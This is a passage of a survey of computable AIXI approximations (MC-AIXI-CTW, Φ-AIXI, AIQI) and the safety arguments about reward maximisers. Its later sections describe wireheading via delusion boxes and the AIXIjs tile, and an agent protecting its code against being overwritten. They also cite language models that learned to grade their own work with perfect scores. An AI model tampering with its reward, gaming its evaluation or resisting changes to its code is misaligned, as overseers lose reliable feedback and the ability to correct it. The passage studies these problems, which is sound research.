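| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
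| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

MC-AIXI-CTW needed a lot of experience for such simple games. TicTacToe took half a million moves against an opponent that plays at random, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, took five million cycles.

The one-step planner nearly matched ρUCT on almost every problem, so for most of them a good model mattered more than good planning. The clear exception is Extended Tiger, where the agent starts on a chair, hears the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before opening a door. Listening is worthwhile only if the agent then stands up and opens the correct door, which seldom happens when the later actions are random. The one-step planner's score of −0.97 per cycle is close to what it would get by listening forever.

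### Pacman and the agent's limits

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent was not given the maze's layout. It received 16 bits of observation per cycle, covering nearby walls, any ghosts or food in direct line of sight, a rough smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score was still rising with more experience and more search, but the optimal score was unknown.

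The agent's settings probably explain some of this. It planned only 4 steps ahead. The published reward scheme gives no points for catching a ghost, so hunting ghosts could increase the agent's reward only by making the maze safer later, most likely beyond those four steps. Each cycle is 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles, which may all look alike in a long corridor.

Veness and colleagues name the agent's restricted model class as its first main limitation. The agent will do badly if no suffix tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and it will need an impractical amount of experience if only a large tree does. They thought it could not handle real images or audio.

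The other is exploration, because the planner seeks information only if doing so increases expected reward within the horizon, and longer horizons took too much computation. The agent therefore also took random actions, with a probability that declined over time. Under the published settings, it still chose at random 78% of the time after 2,500 cycles in the cheese maze, and about 60% of the time at the end of the training listed for Extended Tiger and TicTacToe. Random actions made up most of the training on these three problems and on rock-paper-scissors, about a third of it on Tiger and the 4×4 grid, and very little on the 1d maze and Kuhn poker. Because the agent used random actions on every problem, the experiments hardly test AIXI's own solution to exploration, but they are good evidence for CTW as a learner and ρUCT as a planner.

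### Later approximations

Suffix trees are also limited because they use only the last few bits of the history as context. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, replaced those bits with logical predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history. Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, selects useful predicates from a large set, runs a form of CTW over them, and plans with ρUCT. The main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people, whom the agent could quarantine or vaccinate in groups. One observation contains a test result for each person, so 96 recent bits would cover less than a tenth of it. A predicate can instead indicate whether the observed infection rate is above some level.

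The agent started with 1,489 predicates. When vaccines were weak, it learned to end the epidemic by quarantining almost constantly, and when they were strong, it mostly vaccinated. It beat U-Tree and another decision-tree method, neither of which improved on this problem. But it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice is a waste, because no combination of its predicates could express this. With predicates selected by a standard random forest instead of the paper's own method, the agent's performance got worse during training.

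In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a human operator supply new models while the agent is running. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, weights each model by how well it has predicted rewards, and treats a new model as if its past predictions had been exactly as good as the agent's own. This prevents the mixture's past errors from holding back a good new model. The total squared error in value, compared with the best sequence of available models, grows in proportion to the number of times that sequence switches models and the logarithm of the number of models seen.

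In the experiments, a new model replaced the weakest one every 4,000 steps, and the share of informative predicates in the new models was gradually raised. The human operator was simulated by drawing predicates from lists of informative and uninformative ones. The agent far outperformed the decision-tree methods on a small taxi problem and on the epidemic. On rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree but eventually played optimally. The paper acknowledges that the method places a "huge burden of learning" on the expert. Both agents cover far more environments than suffix trees over recent bits, but they need someone who knows roughly which predicates are informative.

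Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the search. Their agent, AIQI-CTW, uses CTW to predict its total reward over the next few steps for each possible action, rather than to model the environment, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Each decision therefore takes much less computation. With equal computing time, AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid.

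However, the comparison favours agents that decide quickly. Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles, although the original agent had needed five million for Kuhn poker, and on the grid they gave it 40 simulations per move instead of 500. They note that it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. AIQI also has a weakness that a planner with a correct model avoids. Its predictions depend on the agent's past behaviour, so an action that would be excellent with the right follow-up looks poor if the follow-up has usually been wrong. Kim and Lee construct an environment in which an AIQI agent that learns from another policy's mistakes keeps avoiding the best first move, except when it explores at random.

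## What the approximations add to safety arguments about reward maximisers

AIXI serves as a test case in AI safety because its only aim is to maximise reward. The safety arguments concern an agent that nobody can run, so we should check which steps still hold for an agent with limited computing power.

### Taking over the reward signal

Wireheading means gaining reward by altering the reward signal or the sensors instead of doing the intended task. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. According to the online article *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users wanted to train it to do. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent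 Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) put a similar argument in a formal setting.

Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its percepts before it receives them. Each action has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other is a small program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. A reward maximiser can have the box replace every reward with the maximum, 1, and leave the observations unchanged, so the agent still sees its surroundings.

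Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches by about 91%. Both may well switch earlier, since the calculation assumes that honest work earns perfect rewards wherever there is no box.

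Ring and Orseau give an "argument" for this "statement", not a proof, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. That is a substantial assumption for AIXI, which may explore too little. They also find that changing the goal doesn't necessarily help, because agents that want to reach a goal defined by their observations, or to predict their observations correctly, use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because a box that it programmed itself hides the more complex world outside.

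A wireheading agent may still act to protect its code. In a second set-up, the environment can overwrite that code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because losing the code would stop the maximum reward.

AIXItl has the same incentive as AIXI to tamper with its reward, because the value it tries to maximise counts all reward received, whatever the source. It tampers only if its pool contains a program that does so and that program outputs the highest estimate of its own value. The limits on time, program length and proof length can therefore delay wireheading, but they don't remove the incentive.

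MC-AIXI-CTW would have more trouble discovering that it could tamper with its reward. Context tree weighting generalises only between histories that end in similar bits, so the agent could not watch an engineer adjust a sensor and conclude that it could do the same. It would probably have to tamper by accident first. After that, its trees could learn that one maximum reward tends to follow another, and a planner that looks a few steps ahead would have strong reason to tamper again.

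### The AIXIjs experiments

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) added a wireheading opportunity to a program that runs AIXI-like agents in a web browser. The agents plan with ρUCT and use models of small gridworlds that Aslanides built by hand, because learning with context tree weighting would have been too slow for a demonstration. In the standard task, the agent looks for a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 per step, and each move reduces its reward by 1. The wireheading version adds a tile that alters the agent's sensors so that it perceives every later reward as roughly 10¹⁶.

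At first the agent searches for the dispenser. When the tile comes within its planning horizon of 6 steps, it gives up the search and heads for the tile. Once it reaches the tile, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

What this result shows depends on whether the agent had to learn what the tile does. It almost certainly did not, though Aslanides doesn't say so for the wireheading run. The standard model contains one hypothesis for each possible position of the dispenser and fixes everything else at its true value. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019), which extends the program, also describes an agent that knows every cell except the dispenser. In the wireheading run, the agent also went straight to a tile it had never visited, which it could hardly have done if it had to learn the tile's effect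 from experience.

The agent chose between two options that its model already described. Six steps on the dispenser are worth about 450, while even a one-in-ten-trillion chance of a single reward of 10¹⁶ has an expected value of 1,000. Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser, and the run is best read as an illustration of that claim.

It does not test Ring and Orseau's assumption that an agent would find out that its sensors can be altered. The short horizon was also the only thing that kept the agent on its task beforehand.

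Majha and colleagues added three more tiles. One rewrites the reward function so that every place gives the maximum reward, and the other two make the agent see gold all around it. On grids from 7×7 to 20×20, their agents sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but took it consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. Better planning therefore makes wireheading more likely when the agent knows the layout of its world.

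### Treating reward as evidence

One objection is that the agent's goal is at fault, not its intelligence. An agent that cares about the state of the world gains nothing by fooling its sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept this but point out that somebody then has to write down a utility function, a rule that scores every state of the world. They instead propose an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function.

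The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will show reward $r$ in state $s$, tampering included. $C(u)$ is its prior over utility functions, from which it derives $C(r \mid s)$, the probability of $r$ if the sensor is honest. The agent may take an action only if the two agree, $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$, for every reward and every state that could result. Under this rule, the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about $u$ in any particular direction, and the value of an action $a$ reduces to

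$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The observed reward has dropped out, so there is nothing to gain by faking it.

In one example, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing as −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. Without the rule, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Only the second function allows a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good. The rule blocks this because the agent is certain the fixed sensor will read 1, while an unaltered sensor would read 1 with probability 1/3. Losing without altering the sensor has an expected utility of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which scores 0.

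The theorem assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree wherever the sensors are intact, that at least one action satisfies the rule, and that the sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. It also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a toy world of 20 states, where an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a corrupted sensor. Under most settings, the rule left their own agent with only honest states. Extending the method to a long series of actions was still an open problem. Neither AIXItl nor MC-AIXI-CTW could adopt it as it stands, because both evaluate percepts and have no separate description of the world's state for a utility function to evaluate.

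### An agent outside its own world

Another objection, the anvil problem, is that AIXI would not understand that an anvil falling on its computer would destroy it. This objection is associated with Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares. In the AIXI equation, an environment program receives actions as input and prints percepts, and the agent's own computation happens outside that program. AIXI is also uncomputable, while all its hypotheses are computable. AIXI therefore cannot consider itself part of the environment, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

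Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI can represent its own death through the probability missing from its mixture. If death means zero reward from then on, an agent whose rewards are all positive will try to avoid it, and one whose rewards are all negative will seek it. But an agent can't learn about death by dying, so it would have to infer the danger from milder events, such as a knock that disables a camera. Its hypotheses would also have to connect the camera with the computer that chooses its actions.

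AIXItl avoids part of the problem because a world that contains a computer running it is computable, and so is among the environments in the universal mixture ξ. The bounded mixture with the same time limit $t$ does not include that world, because simulating AIXItl takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle. For the same reason, no program in AIXItl's pool can simulate AIXItl, although these programs may still be able to prove something about it.

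Because AIXItl is computable, it can appear in its own hypotheses, but this doesn't settle the harder problem of how it should reason about its own actions. An environment program that simulates the whole world also computes what AIXItl will do. Yet the program takes an action as input, and AIXItl has to evaluate actions it won't take. If the program ignores the input, AIXItl's choice appears to make no difference. If the program replaces the simulated action with the input, it models AIXItl as acting on the world from outside.

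MC-AIXI-CTW is worse off than AIXI in one respect, because it cannot represent death as missing probability. Its trees divide all the probability for each next bit between 0 and 1, so the agent always assigns probability 1 to receiving another percept. A designer could only represent death as an endless series of percepts with low reward.

Connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code is not a simple fix. The online essay *failures of an embodied aixi* objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter replied that it would still be AIXItl for the first step, but would probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification. The commenter added that any agent without detailed knowledge of its environment has this problem.

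Other variants change what the agent predicts. Self-AIXI (2023) predicts its own future actions as well as its percepts. It chooses the action that looks best if it then behaves as predicted, which replaces much of AIXI's search through future plans. Self-AIXI still keeps its policy separate from the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes. Each universe generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and can include changes to the agent itself.

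An embedded agent's own choice is evidence about the rest of the universe. Suppose two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate. Each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it sees its action as an independent input, but an embedded agent can cooperate because it reasons that its copy will choose as it does. Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple universes encourages this reasoning, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents.

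To let these agents include one another in their hypotheses, the theory uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues enlarge the set of hypotheses until the agent fits, whereas AIXItl is small enough to fit into ξ. Their main results are theorems about ideal agents and don't yet show how a program on a real computer would learn to protect that computer.

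### Beliefs that the agent never tests

In another paper from 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how much AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior. Take any computable policy π and scale rewards so that the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1. Define an environment ν that behaves like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the first deviation. Now give the agent a *dogmatic prior*, for example

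$$\xi' = 0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so the agent's experience cannot change their weights. Deviating from π has an expected value of at most 0.01, because ν gives no reward after a deviation. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as π's value under ξ is above 0.01, even if another policy would earn nearly 1.

The new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, and the bound on its prediction errors rises by only ln 100, or about 4.6. But that bound covers predictions only for the actions the agent takes, so the agent keeps believing the false threat.

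Aslanides reproduced the effect with an agent that believes the neighbouring squares are very probably traps. A trap gives a reward of −5 per step for ever, and waiting in the corner gives −1 per step. If the agent assigns a 99% probability to a trap and looks six steps ahead, moving is worth about −25 even if the remaining 1% is assigned to a dispenser next door, while waiting is worth −6. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole run, although there were no traps.

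Less extreme priors also affect how much reward the agent earns. When Aslanides used a model in which every tile had its own chance of being a dispenser, the agent sometimes found the only dispenser and then left to look for others. It earned considerably less than an agent whose model assumed exactly one dispenser.

AIXItl inherits a dogmatic prior through ξ, whatever its time and length limits. Under the prior above, no valid program that deviates from π can claim more than a hundredth of the maximum, so any program that follows π and has a higher proved claim will outrank it. MC-AIXI-CTW starts with no such threat, because its estimators initially give 0 and 1 equal probability. The random actions in its experiments also offer some protection, because a single deviation followed by a normal reward would refute ν. But if the threat were real, the same action would be fatal, which is why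 the agent's theory assumes that no mistake is permanent.

The theory doesn't specify which universal machine is the natural one, so a designer could end up with a dogmatic prior without intending to. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice. They suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which would let the data shape the prior.

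### Do the arguments apply to trained neural networks?

Opinions differ on how relevant AIXI is to the systems that companies build. According to the online essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, researchers on the foundations of agency often use AIXI as a negative example, while many leading machine-learning researchers view it more favourably. Part of Hutter's 2024 talk on artificial superintelligence (ASI), "ASI Safety via AIXI", relied on a theorem that an unconstrained general AI would inevitably wirehead, according to a listener's account in the forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*.

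The best argument for applying the theory is that AI systems approach AIXI as they become more capable. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large network to predict internet-scale data approximates universal prediction, and that the approximation improves with scale. Adding search and planning would produce an agent with roughly AIXI's design. They say these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and that it is an open question to what extent models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning learn to make decisions this way. That question matters most for wireheading, because accurate prediction creates no incentive to tamper with a reward until a system uses the predictions to maximise it.

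The case against treating trained networks as reward maximisers rests on how they are trained. AIXI calculates which future actions will bring the most reward. Common reinforcement learning methods instead make behaviour that earned reward in the past more likely, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. A network trained this way may acquire habits or goals that went along with reward, without representing reward as something to be maximised. If it never tampered with its reward during training, then training did not reinforce tampering. Once training ends, its parameters are usually frozen, and there may be no reward signal left to seize.

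Defenders of the AIXI view can reply that training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If a network can model the process that produces its reward, acting on that model may earn more than following habits, and training would then strengthen the tendency to do so.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. An online summary of the paper reports that when the models' grades for their own work determined their reward, they learned to give themselves perfect tens and ignored the task. Separating the grades from the reward mostly solved the problem.

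Trained networks can therefore learn to exploit a reward channel they control. Both sides can explain this result, however, because training directly rewarded every inflated grade. AIXI would tamper as soon as its model predicted that tampering would increase its reward, even if it had never tampered before. The AIXIjs agent did this only because its model already included the tile. A trained network that worked out for itself how to alter its reward, and did so without any earlier reward for tampering, would be stronger evidence for the AIXI view.
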